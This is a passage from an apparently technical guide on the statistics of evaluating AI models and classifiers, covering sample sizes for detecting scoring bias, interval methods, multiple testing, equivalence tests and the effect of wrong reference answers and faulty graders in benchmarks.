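| 0.5 | 20 | 40 |
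| 0.2 | 125 | 251 |
| 0.1 | 502 | 1,004 |
| 0.05 | 2,007 | 4,014 |

Detecting a bias half as large requires four times as many essays. The size of the smaller group also limits how small a gap an evaluator can detect. With only 100 essays by second-language writers, an evaluator can't reliably detect a gap much below 0.22 points, however many essays by native speakers are available.

Sensitivity is harder to measure precisely because only the truly positive items count. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) calculates that measuring a sensitivity of 90 percent to within 5 points takes about 145 positive cases. If 20 percent of comments are toxic, an auditor would have to label about 725 comments from each group. Real audits often have fewer cases per group. In *KAISEN* (2026), a fairness audit of clinical risk models,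 the median subgroup had 308 patients and the smallest had 30.

### Small samples

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, by which the averages of large samples approximately follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova object in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) that many specialised tests are too small for this approximation. In their simulations with 100 right-or-wrong questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95 percent of the time did so only 92.5 percent of the time.

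The problem is clearest when the observed rate is close to 0 or 100 percent. If a classifier catches all 20 toxic comments in a sample, the usual formula gives a sensitivity of 100 percent with a margin of error of zero. The Wilson interval runs from 84 to 100 percent, because it shifts the estimate towards 50 percent, much as adding two hits and two misses to the sample would. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson and Bayesian intervals for simple proportions.

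The bootstrap, a popular alternative, doesn't solve the problem. It draws many new samples from the original one, with replacement, and takes the range that contains the middle 95 percent of their means. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found that most bootstrap intervals were too narrow and strongly advises against using them with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo's software reports no statistics below 15 items. For F1, which has no simple formula for its interval, Anglin suggests adding one imaginary item to each cell of the confusion matrix before resampling. In simulations with 30 to 100 texts, the plain bootstrap intervals seldom contained the true F1 even 90 percent of the time, while the adjusted intervals nearly always contained it about 95 percent of the time.

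The two sides agree that Miller's formula works with thousands of items. It is also less risky for average essay scores than for rates near 0 or 100 percent. With few essays, the evaluator can replace 1.96 with the larger value from the t distribution, which is 2.78 for five essays and 2.05 for thirty. This correction is usually enough unless a few huge errors dominate the average.

### Related items

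All these formulas assume that the items are independent. Five questions about the same passage are not, because a model that misreads the passage may get all five wrong. The design effect shows how much such clusters increase the variance of a mean:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the number of items in each cluster and r is the correlation between errors within a cluster. With five questions per passage and r = 0.2, the design effect is 1.8. An evaluator with 500 questions on 100 passages has only as much information as 278 unrelated questions would give, and the 502 items in the table above become about 904.

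Miller calculated the effect for three public tests, using Anthropic's models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one, so the questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 unrelated ones. The ratio was 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test, and 1.88 for MGSM, which contains 250 maths problems, each in ten languages.

Clusters can also make a comparison more precise. MGSM has the same problems in Spanish and Thai, so anyone comparing a model's errors in the two languages can pair the two versions of each problem and take advantage of the similarity within each cluster.

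The number of clusters matters as well as the number of items. In Anglin's simulation of 20 people who had each written about 30 texts, one type of interval that allowed for the design effect contained the true value 93.0 percent of the time. Also allowing for the small number of people raised this to 94.7 percent. Similarly, 10,000 essays on five topics include only five topics, so they provide very little evidence about how a model would score essays on a sixth.

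### The smallest sample that shows a bias

Kucia and colleagues, whose essay-scoring results are described above, also estimated how many essays it takes to detect a bias. They started with five essays and calculated a 95 percent bootstrap interval for the mean signed error. They then added five essays at a time until the interval excluded zero, and recorded that sample size. They did this for 200 combinations of model, trait, prompt and part of a collection.

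The median number of essays needed for the interval to exclude zero was 5 on ELLIPSE, 5 on DREsS and 10 on ASAP 2.0. The largest numbers were 85, 650 and 1,460, and for two combinations on DREsS the interval never excluded zero. The study concludes that small samples are often enough to detect a bias in traits such as grammar.

An evaluator who copied the procedure while collecting essays would get too many false alarms. One reason is that bootstrap intervals from five essays are unreliable. If all five errors are positive, every resample has a positive mean, so the interval excludes zero however small the errors are. A model whose errors are equally likely to be positive or negative will make five errors of the same sign one time in sixteen. For normally distributed errors, figures in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) imply that a nominal 95 percent bootstrap interval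 from five essays excludes the true mean about 15 percent of the time.

The other reason is that each new test of the data is another chance of a false alarm. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated studies with no real effect, testing the data up to 100 times as it accumulated and stopping at the first significant result. This produced a false alarm in 37.6 percent of the studies, instead of the intended 5 percent. The essay procedure would probably have a higher false alarm rate over the same range, since it starts with fewer items and tests more often.

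The published minimums may not have this problem, however. Kucia and colleagues don't make clear whether each interval used only the essays added so far or resamples of that size from the whole collection. If they used resamples, the minimum should be close to (1.96 × s/bias)². The table compares this prediction with their results for Llama 3.1 70B. The calculated figures are approximate because they use standard deviations derived from the published kappas and spreads.

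| Trait and prompt | Mean signed error | Published minimums, two parts | Calculated minimum | Essays for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0, overall, short | −0.39 | 20 and 20 | 16 | 33 |
| ELLIPSE, Cohesion, short | −0.12 | 70 and 85 | 85 | 173 |
| DREsS, Content, short | +0.18 | 95 and 100 | 105 | 214 |
| ASAP 2.0, overall, full | −0.05 | 515 and 1,460 | 1,130 | 2,310 |

The fit is close enough to suggest that they resampled the whole collection. If so, the minimums are too low for planning, but for a different reason. A new sample of the calculated minimum size has only about a 50 percent chance of showing the bias, and raising that chance to 80 percent takes about twice as many essays.

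The minimum number of essays found for one set may also be wrong for another. For organisation on DREsS with the short prompt, the minimum was 25 essays in one part of the collection and 525 in the other.

The conclusion about grammar still looks right. On ELLIPSE, Llama 3.1 70B scored grammar 1.04 points too low on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.63. Five essays with that mean and spread would give a 95% t interval from −1.82 to −0.26, which excludes zero even without the bootstrap. But five essays are too few to measure the size of the bias precisely, and it could be anywhere from a quarter of a point to nearly two points.

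### Stopping early without false alarms

The simplest safeguard is to choose the sample size in advance and test once. Even one extra test requires a stricter cut-off. *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) considers a researcher who will double the sample if the first test is not significant. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 5 percent, the researcher has to raise the cut-off in both tests from the usual 1.96 standard errors to 2.18.

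Evaluators who want to check results continually can use a confidence sequence, a series of wider intervals designed to hold at every sample size at once. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) compared this sequential method with ordinary tests on simulated surveys with no real effect, testing after every 10 respondents from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary tests gave a false alarm in about 35 percent of the surveys, and the sequential method in fewer than 5 percent. The sequential method has lower power at any given sample size. In a real survey of attitudes to asylum seekers, ordinary intervals excluded zero for 24 of 27 effects, and the confidence sequences for 20.

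An evaluator can also stop testing when the estimate is precise enough, whether or not it is significant. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes Bayesian rules of this kind for testing language models. The rules assume that the model doesn't change during the test and that the items arrive in random order. The evaluator may have to shuffle the items, since the testing program Inspect doesn't do so by default. Bayesian conclusions don't formally depend on the stopping rule, but Patra and Jha caution that researchers who stop as soon as the Bayesian evidence looks good can still raise too many false alarms.

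### Many subgroups

An evaluator who tests 20 independent subgroups at the 5 percent level has a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm, even if the model has no bias in any of them. The most extreme subgroup will also look worse than it is. With 64 essays in each subgroup and a standard deviation of 0.8, the largest of the 20 mean errors will be about +0.19 by chance alone.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent significance level by the number of tests. With one test for each of 20 subgroups, each test has to be significant at the 0.25 percent level, and detecting a bias of 0.1 takes about 950 essays per subgroup instead of 502. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) used the correction when comparing each subgroup of patients with everyone outside it. Arawjo recommends methods that lose less power when the comparisons are correlated,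 such as the Romano–Wolf procedure, but only with at least 30 items.

A looser approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. It suits a first screening, where the evaluator will check every finding again. The stricter correction is better if a single finding could lead a school to abandon a model.

No correction makes up for subgroups that are too small. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), only 57 of 156 patient subgroups had enough cases for adequate power, and the largest estimate had substantial uncertainty. An evaluator who lists only subgroups with statistically significant results will therefore tend to leave out the smallest ones, even if the model's outputs for them are biased.

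An evaluator without a list of subgroups may search the data for the worst one, such as short essays about sport by second-language writers. There are too many possible subgroups to count, so the finding needs to be checked on fresh data. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) shows why, using a search over methods of analysis rather than subgroups. Eleven language models each analysed 240 experiments with no real effect, trying a new method in each of ten rounds. When they could see all the data throughout, they reported a false effect in 9.6 to 12.5 percent of the experiments, depending on the model. When they had to fix each method before seeing the next batch of data, the rate was 5.4 to 7.9 percent.

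The evaluator can split the reference sample, as when developing a prompt, and write down the exact definition of the suspicious subgroup before testing it on the held-out part. If the subgroup is rare, the held-out part may contain too few cases, and the evaluator will have to collect more.

### Trivial biases and claims of no bias

With enough data, almost any bias becomes statistically significant. Kucia and colleagues report p < 0.001 for Llama 3.1 70B's bias of −0.05 points on ASAP 2.0. If the model had no bias, a deviation this large would occur in fewer than one in a thousand samples. But the bias is only one lost point for every twenty pupils, too little to matter for most purposes.

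In a study of fairness, missing a real bias is a more dangerous mistake than reporting a false one. A non-significant difference may only mean that the sample was too small, as with Guo and colleagues' test on five questions. A supplier who wanted a favourable result could get one by testing very few essays from each group.

To claim that a model has no material bias, the evaluator needs an equivalence test. Before seeing the results, the evaluator sets a margin based on how large a bias would matter. For an exam, this might be the smallest average shift that would change a noticeable number of grades. The evaluator then calculates a 90 percent confidence interval for the bias, using a multiplier of 1.645 instead of 1.96, and claims equivalence only if the whole interval lies within the margin. The interval is set at 90 percent because the test consists of two one-sided tests at the 5 percent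 level, one for each end of the margin.

Here are four invented results with a margin of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.8:

| Essays | Mean signed error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | −0.05 | −0.06 to −0.04 | −0.06 to −0.04 | A bias, but too small to matter |
| 1,000 | +0.02 | −0.03 to +0.07 | −0.02 to +0.06 | No material bias |
| 1,000 | +0.20 | +0.15 to +0.25 | +0.16 to +0.24 | A material bias |
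| 100 | +0.05 | −0.11 to +0.21 | −0.08 to +0.18 | Undecided |

The second and fourth results would both be "not significant" in an ordinary test, but only the second supports a claim of no material bias.

Showing equivalence takes at least as much data as detecting a bias. If the true bias is exactly zero, the evaluator needs about 548 essays for an 80 percent chance of passing with a margin of 0.1, or about 1,096 per group when comparing two groups. If the true bias is 0.05, the number for a single mean rises to about 1,580. A wider margin makes the test easier to pass, so it matters who chose the margin and why. A claim of no material bias in any of 20 subgroups requires all 20 to pass. It needs no correction for multiple testing, because a single failure blocks the claim, but every subgroup has to be large enough to pass on its own.

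## When the reference answer or the scoring rule is wrong

A larger sample reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct a wrong answer key. A reference error is a mistake in the reference answer or in the question it belongs to, such as a physics problem that leaves out a necessary assumption. The scoring rule, which decides whether an output agrees with the reference answer, can also be wrong, for example if it rejects "four" because the key has "4". Unlike a poor choice of proxy or a genuine dispute among annotators, these are mistakes that a careful expert would usually recognise.

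### How wrong references add to the error rate

Suppose that every question has two possible answers. The model is wrong on a share e of the questions, the reference is wrong on a share r, and the two kinds of mistake are unrelated. The model and the reference disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so

disagreement rate = e(1 − r) + r(1 − e).

The first term covers the model's real errors. The second covers correct outputs that count as errors because the reference is wrong. If both are wrong, they give the same answer, and the evaluator counts the output as correct. With r = 5 percent, the formula gives:

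| Model's true error rate | Real errors counted | Correct outputs counted as errors | Apparent error rate | Share due to wrong references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19.0% | 4.0% | 23.0% | 17% |
| 5% | 4.75% | 4.75% | 9.5% | 50% |
| 1% | 0.95% | 4.95% | 5.9% | 84% |

A flawed answer key that does little harm to a study of a weak model can ruin a study of a strong one. An evaluator who looks for a pattern in the apparent errors of the model in the last row will mostly be studying mistakes in the key.

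Errors in the reference distort the ratio between two models' error rates more than the difference. A model with a true error rate of 2 percent makes twice as many errors as one with 1 percent, but their apparent rates are 6.8 and 5.9 percent, a ratio of only 1.15. The difference is 0.9 points, close to the true 1 point. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found in simulations that comparisons of two medical tests were also more biased when expressed as odds ratios than as differences, even when neither test shared its errors with the reference.

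The two kinds of mistake are often related, since a blurry photograph is hard for people and models alike. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) derives a formula for references that are less reliable on some items than on others. With two possible answers, it becomes

apparent error rate = e(1 − r) + r(1 − e) + 2 Cov(gᵢ, rᵢ),

where gᵢ is the model's chance of being right on item i, rᵢ is the chance that the reference is wrong on it, and Cov is their covariance. Suppose that the model and the reference are always right on half of the items, and that on the other half the model is wrong 40 percent of the time and the reference 10 percent. The averages are again 20 and 5 percent, but the covariance is −0.01 and the apparent error rate is 21 percent instead of 23.

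### Reference errors and gaps between groups

Now suppose that a model is wrong on 5 percent of the items from each of two groups, while the reference is wrong on 2 percent of the first group's items and 10 percent of the second's. The apparent error rates are

0.05 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 6.8 percent,

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 14.0 percent.

The model is equally accurate for both groups, so the whole gap of 7.2 points comes from errors in the reference. Such errors could occur if the annotators understood one group's dialect less well. Reference errors can also hide a real gap. If the model were wrong on 10 percent of the first group's items and 2 percent of the second's, the same reference errors would make both apparent error rates 11.6 percent.

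As with the crowd workers' labels earlier, random mistakes make the rarer answer look more common in the reference than it is. A reference that is equally unreliable for both groups can therefore create a disparity when the groups' base rates differ. In this invented example, a classifier labels all 1,000 comments from each group correctly, and annotators mislabel a random 5 percent of each group's comments.

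| | Group with 500 toxic comments | Group with 100 toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Comments labelled toxic by annotators | 500 | 140 |
| Harmless comments among these | 25 | 45 |
| Apparent false negative rate | 5% | 32% |
| Apparent false positive rate | 5% | 0.6% |

The perfect classifier seems to miss a third of the toxic comments in the second group.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) tested how sensitive such comparisons are to wrong labels, using real data that included income records and online comments. They kept each trained model fixed, flipped up to 30 percent of the test labels at random and measured the change in each group's calibration error, the gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Flipping 10 percent of the labels in an income-prediction task changed the calibration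 error by at least 20 percent. In every task, the percentage change was greater for the smallest group than for the largest.

Part of this effect is arithmetic. If a model gives each comment in a set a 0.9 probability of being toxic, and 90 percent of them are, its probabilities are correct. After a random tenth of the labels flip, only 82 percent of those comments are labeled toxic (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and the model looks overconfident. A probability of 0.5 would still look correct, so a group with more confident predictions is affected more.

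The experiment is good evidence that wrong labels can make a fairness audit wrong, but it can't show how wrong real audits are. Adebayo and colleagues treated the original labels as correct and flipped them at the same rate in every group, whereas real annotators may make most of their mistakes on one group. The percentage changes also depend on the starting value, so a one-point rise in calibration error is a 100 percent change from 1 point but a 20 percent change from 5.

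### A model that shares the reference's mistakes

Let s be the share of items on which the model and the reference are both wrong. With two possible answers,

disagreement rate = e + r − 2s.

If the mistakes are unrelated, s equals e × r, which gives the first formula again. If the model makes exactly the same mistakes as the reference, e, r and s are equal and the disagreement rate is zero.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments in a regional dialect are toxic, and the annotators wrongly label 90 of the harmless ones as toxic. Model F learned from similar annotators and makes the same 90 mistakes, while model G makes none.

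| | True errors | Apparent errors | True mean signed error | Apparent mean signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model F | 90 | 0 | +0.09 | 0 |
| Model G | 0 | 90 | 0 | −0.09 |

An evaluator would choose model F and conclude that model G misses 90 of 190 toxic comments.

A program that calculates reference answers can also make consistent mistakes. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examined a test on tax rules whose instructions required models to replace a negative amount with zero at one step. The program that calculated the reference answers omitted this step. When the researchers restored it, 27 of the 300 reference answers changed. The omission could only make an amount too low, so a model that followed the instructions would have seemed to overstate it, while a model that also skipped the step would have matched the reference answer.

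### Physics questions with wrong answers

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) reports an audit of six physics benchmarks, which are public sets of test questions. For four of them, physics PhD students reviewed 250 questions on which the benchmark's own scoring had marked OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol wrong. For each question, they decided whether the error was in the question or its reference answer, in the grading, or in the model's answer.

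| Benchmark | Questions reviewed | Faulty question or reference | Correct answer rejected by grader | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |

On the first three benchmarks, which draw on public sources, 148 of the 152 cases were faults in the benchmark or its grading. Some of the mistakes were easy to spot in HLE-Physics, the physics part of a collection of expert-written questions called Humanity's Last Exam. One question asked for a ratio of two quantities that are never negative, but its reference answer was −√2. The correct value was 2 − √2.

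After the researchers removed the faulty questions and replaced the graders, GPT-5.6-Sol's average score rose from 26.5 to 90.2 percent on PHYBench and from 47.3 to 78.7 percent on HLE-Physics. Many of the rejected answers were almost certainly right. The corrected scores are less certain, because these four audits covered only questions the model had failed on every attempt. It had up to five attempts per question on PHYBench and HLE-Physics, and one on the other two.

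HLE-Physics shows what this selection does to a score. Of its 202 text-only questions, GPT-5.6-Sol had solved 104 at least once, and nobody reviewed those. The students reviewed the other 98 and found 86 faulty. The final set of 116 questions therefore consisted of 104 that the model had already solved and 12 that it had not. The original score came from separate runs, but if the model failed the 86 faulty questions in those runs too, it had already scored

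0.473 × 202 / 116 = 82 percent

on the questions that remained. Removing questions can therefore account for the entire rise. Removing them was still right if they had no valid answer. But if some of the 104 solved questions had wrong keys that matched wrong answers, the corrected score is too high, and this audit had no way to find out.

The reviewers saw the model's answer and a preliminary review by an AI system, both of which could have influenced them. Two students reviewed 196 of the questions and disagreed about 56, or 29 percent. In 34 of those cases they disagreed only about whether the benchmark or the grader was at fault, so they disagreed about whether the model was wrong less than 29 percent of the time.

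The audits of the other two benchmarks included questions whether or not the model had failed them. Experts reviewed all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, and found faults in 30. They repaired 29 and dropped one. GPT-5.6-Sol's score then rose from 61.0 to 87.2 percent under the same grader. This is the study's most convincing comparison, because the set of questions hardly changed and a correction could lower the score as well as raise it. However, only one expert reviewed each question, and adding an assumption to clarify a question can also make it easier.

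The official answers to the last benchmark, CritPt, are not public, so the experts worked out their own. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6 percent on the original wording of the 56 questions they covered, compared with a published 32.3 percent on all 70. It would have scored 66 percent overall even if it had gotten the other 14 wrong. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation. Without the official answers, they couldn't tell whether the official answer key or the grading program was responsible, and the two scores also came from different runs.

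### Mislabelled images among the difficult ones

People who build harder benchmarks often keep only the items that current models get wrong. An accurate model always fails an item with a wrong label, so this filter also keeps mislabelled items. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect on the 50,000 images in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Other researchers had relabelled these images, so Guo could count the original mistakes.

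By the more recent relabelling, 11.1 percent of the original labels were wrong. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in one family got wrong, the figure was 61 percent. The link between the two numbers is

θ = πc / f,

where π is the share of wrong labels among all images, θ is their share among the images that pass the filter, f is the share of all images that pass, and c is the share of mislabelled images that pass. Here f is 1,892 / 50,000, or 3.8 percent. Solving for c gives

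c = θf / π = 0.61 × 0.038 / 0.111 = 21 percent.

The same calculation for correctly labelled images gives 0.39 × 0.038 / 0.889 = 1.7 percent, so a mislabelled image was about 12 times as likely to pass the filter as a correctly labelled one. The other 79 percent of mislabelled images did not pass because at least one classifier predicted the wrong label and received credit for it.

Many of the correctly labelled images that passed were also poor tests of a classifier because they showed several labelled objects. Only 11 percent of the images that passed had a correct label, showed one labelled object and contained nothing that any classifier had named. The exact figures depend on who did the relabelling. An earlier relabelling project judged 15.7 percent of all the original labels wrong, and 69 percent of those on images that all 66 classifiers missed. The two projects agreed on 86 percent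 of the images.

ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark built with such a filter. According to the more recent relabelling, 32 percent of its ImageNet photographs had no correct label among the accepted answers. Guo corrected the scores in two ways. Accepting the newly found labels as well as the original ones raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5 to 70.5 percent. Accepting only the newly found labels, on the images that had one, raised it from 64.3 to 65.3 percent. Under this stricter correction, 26 percent of the model's apparent errors were right, but 13 percent of its apparent successes were wrong. A correction that can only add credit misses these false successes, so it exaggerates how much a faulty answer key lowered the model's score.

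A filtered benchmark doesn't necessarily have many wrong labels. For ImageNet-A, people also selected clear pictures of single objects. An annotator who could not see the models' outputs checked 200 of the images and was unsure about 60. The annotator judged 10 percent of the other 140 to be mislabeled, which is close to the rate in ImageNet as a whole. Depending on how many of the 60 uncertain labels are wrong, the true rate for the 200 images could be anywhere from 7 to 37 percent.

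### Wrong answers in a database benchmark

BIRD tests whether a model can turn a question in English into SQL, a language for querying databases. In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) checked the reference answers to 200 randomly chosen BIRD tasks by hand and found that 68, or 34 percent, were faulty. A random sample includes tasks that models seemed to get right, so it can be used to estimate the overall rate of faulty reference answers, which a review of only the models' failures can't do.

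The program SALUS compares each reference answer with SQL from four language models. After correction for the program's own mistakes, an estimated 37 percent of the annotations in BIRD's development set were wrong (95 percent confidence interval, 30 to 43 percent). Other audits of BIRD and a similar benchmark found rates from 7 to more than 50 percent. The audits used different methods and definitions of an error, and a strict auditor may count ambiguous questions as errors.

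A single review by experts does not guarantee that an answer key is correct. The 37 percent applies to a version of BIRD that its maintainers had already revised in November 2025, with help from PhD students and engineers. Of the 68 errors in the random sample, 47 were unchanged after the revision. The published detection rates imply that about 69 of the same 200 tasks were faulty afterward, so some of the changes must have been inadequate or introduced new mistakes.

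SALUS has difficulty detecting mistakes that the models share with the reference. In a separate test set, it detected 127 of 134 SQL errors but only 4 of 7 errors caused by inconsistent data, where every model worked from the same bad records. Seven cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but the shared records plausibly explain the misses.

Zhou and colleagues also calculated how much the errors could change BIRD's ranking of systems. They assumed that each faulty task would change the gap between two systems by the largest possible amount, in a random direction. Under this assumption, only a lead of at least 5.09 percentage points is clear evidence that one system is better, and the top system cannot be distinguished from the next 20. The assumption overstates the effect of many errors, because a wrong reference will often penalise two good systems equally. However, errors that consistently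 favour one system don't cancel out and could produce a larger false lead than the calculation allows for.

### Scoring rules that reject correct answers

On one PHYBench question, GPT-5.6-Sol gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6). The grading program gave it no credit, although the reference answer, (√6/18)P, is the same quantity. The same problem occurs with SQL, where two different queries can retrieve the same information. Many benchmarks therefore compare the queries' results instead of their wording, although a faulty query can return the right result by luck.

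In *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?*, Ye, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for acceptable answers that had been marked wrong in six benchmarks that ask short questions about images. They collected about 37,000 rejected answers from six models and had a judge decide whether each was acceptable. The judge saw the question and the reference answer but not the image. On ST-VQA, which asks about text in photographs, the judge accepted 28 to 48 percent of each model's rejected answers. For example, the scoring rule had rejected "Air France" because the reference answer was "Airfrance". On one set of questions about charts, where most answers are numbers, the judge accepted at most 4 percent.

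The share of rejected answers that the judge accepted varied widely by type of answer. Across the benchmarks, the judge accepted 39 percent of the rejected answers that combined several items and 36 percent of those that repeated text from the image. The rate was lowest for answers such as numbers, dates and yes or no. An evaluator who compared error rates on signs and charts without checking the rejected answers would therefore overstate how much worse the models were at reading signs.

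A scoring rule can create a disparity between groups of people in the same way. Suppose a model reads 90 percent of the names on shop signs correctly in each of two districts. If the rule rejects 2 percent of the correct answers in one district and 15 percent in the other, where names have several accepted spellings, the model will score 88.2 percent in the first and 76.5 percent in the second.

Ye and colleagues audited only rejected answers, so they could not detect wrong answers that had been accepted. A rule that accepts any reply containing the reference answer will accept "not malignant" when the reference answer is "malignant". Such rules can make a model look better than it is, and loosening a strict rule can introduce this problem.

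A benchmark can have both a faulty scoring rule and wrong reference answers. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (Zhang, 2026) revised a set of 1,082 questions about long documents. The original scoring rule treated 1,358,000 and 1358000 as different answers. The revision also changed 106 annotations. One question asked for the percentage change in an allowance that had fallen from 156 to 62. The reference answer was 60.3 percent, without the minus sign, so a model that correctly reported the fall would have appeared to be off by −120.6 percentage points.

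The key was also inconsistent on questions that asked how many of something a document contained when there were none. It gave "0" for 14 of these questions and "Not answerable" for 56, though some were nearly identical in form. A model that always answered "0" would fail many of the 56, and a model that declined to answer would fail the 14. A researcher could mistake either habit for a bias in the model. Zhang looked for mistakes only among questions that one system had answered confidently and scored zero on, so the share of wrong keys in the whole benchmark is unknown.

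### Auditing agreements as well as disagreements

Rechecking only the disagreements is an old practice in medical testing, where it is called discrepant resolution. FDA's guidance for makers of medical tests in the United States, *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), recommends against using it to estimate accuracy. The review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* also notes that researchers typically advise against it because it gives biased estimates. An example in the FDA guidance compares a new test with both an imperfect older method and a reliable diagnosis for 220 people.

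| New test | Older method | People | Truly ill | Truly well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The new test detects 44 of the 51 people who are ill, a sensitivity of 86 percent. Judged by the older method alone, it seems to detect 40 of 44, or 91 percent. If an investigator then obtains the reliable diagnosis for only the nine people on whom the two methods disagree, and assumes that the methods are right whenever they agree, the new test will seem to detect 45 of 46, or 98 percent. This estimate is further from the truth because the extra diagnoses correct mistakes that counted against the new test, while the six ill people whom both methods missed are still counted as healthy.

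Two recent benchmark audits included questions that models had answered correctly. In *BioEVAL*, a set of bioengineering questions, Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) mixed the 20 multiple-choice questions that the fewest models got right with 20 that all of them got right. Reviewers who didn't know which were which flagged 21 of the 40 for revision or removal, so they must have flagged at least one that every model got right. The audit covered only the two extremes, so it gives little evidence about the other 340 questions.

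Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, checked the keys of 612 medical questions in shuffled order.

| How twelve models had answered | Questions audited | Problems upheld | Key plainly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 107 | 65 | 18 |
| Leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 | 4 |
| All correct | 60 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the problems were ambiguous questions or acceptable alternative answers, so the 61 percent in the first row is not the share of keys that were plainly wrong. The zero in the last row comes from only 60 questions, so the true rate could be as high as about 6 percent. The auditor was also a language model, so it would have approved a wrong answer if it shared the mistake with the key and the other twelve models.

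An evaluator can avoid most of these problems with the following procedure:

1. Divide the reference sample into agreements and disagreements, and divide each of these by group if the study compares groups. Draw items at random from every part and record what fraction of each part was drawn.
2. Shuffle the items and give them to qualified reviewers without the model's output, the reference answer or any sign of whether the two agreed.
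3. Have two reviewers answer each item independently from the original material. Allow them to say that it has no answer or more than one, and ask a third to settle differences.
4. Only then compare the reviewers' answer with the output and the reference answer, without showing which is which. Judge the meaning and not the format, so that mistakes in the scoring rule come to light too.
5. Scale the counts up to the full sample, and apply every correction to all the models under comparison, whether it helps or hurts them.

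Suppose a classifier agrees with the reference on 920 of 1,000 comments and disagrees on 80, an apparent error rate of 8 percent. Reviewers check all 80 disagreements and find that the reference is wrong in 40, which would lower the classifier's error rate to 4 percent if they checked nothing else. They also check a random 200 of the 920 agreements and find 4 in which the classifier and the reference are both wrong. Each of these represents 920 / 200 = 4.6 comments, so there are an estimated 18 errors among the agreements. The classifier's estimated error rate is then (40 + 18) / 1,000, or 5.8 percent.

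Four hidden errors are too few for a precise estimate. The 95 percent interval for the total number of hidden errors runs from about 7 to 46, which puts the classifier's error rate between 4.7 and 8.6 percent. Checking more agreements would narrow the interval. If the study compares two groups, each needs its own sample of agreements, because a mistake that the model shares with the reference may be common in one group and rare in the other. Where reviewers find no single correct answer, the evaluator can calculate the result twice, counting those outputs first as correct and then as wrong. If the disparity appears in only one calculation, it depends on how the ambiguous items are scored.

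## Correcting results with a small set of reference answers

An evaluator who has measured a bias can use the same reference answers to remove it from the results. Suppose a model has scored 10,000 essays, with an average of 3.90. Examiners have scored a random 200 of these essays, and on those 200 the model's mean signed error is +0.30. Subtracting this offset gives

corrected mean = mean output − mean signed error = 3.90 − 0.30 = 3.60.

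Mozer (2026) points out in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that survey statisticians have used this formula since the 1970s as the "difference estimator". Machine-learning researchers reintroduced it in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. If the reference sample is random, the corrected mean is right on average however poor the model is, but any bias in the reference answers stays in the result.

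The corrected mean is more precise when the model's errors vary less. Its standard error is roughly the standard deviation of the errors divided by √200, which is 0.057 if the errors have a standard deviation of 0.8. Averaging the 200 examiners' scores and ignoring the model gives a standard error of 0.071 if those scores have a standard deviation of 1.0. With a worse model, whose errors have a standard deviation of 1.2, the corrected mean has a standard error of 0.085, and the evaluator would do better to use the examiners' scores alone.

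### When one offset is not enough

An offset corrects the average score, but it corrects individual scores only if the model makes the same error on all of them. In the earlier example of ten essays, model C did this, but model D gave only 3s and 4s and had an offset of zero. The evaluator could instead replace each of model D's scores with the average reference score of the essays that received it, which turns its 3s into 2.6 and its 4s into 4.4. This undoes some of the compression, but an essay that deserves a 2 still gets the same score as one that deserves a 3.

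When the bias varies with the score, an offset from one set of essays can also be wrong for another. In the section on groups, a model that compressed the scale had an offset of −0.15 for native speakers, who wrote mostly strong essays, and +0.15 for second-language writers. Correcting the second-language writers' scores with the native speakers' offset would add 0.15 points to an average that was already 0.15 too high.

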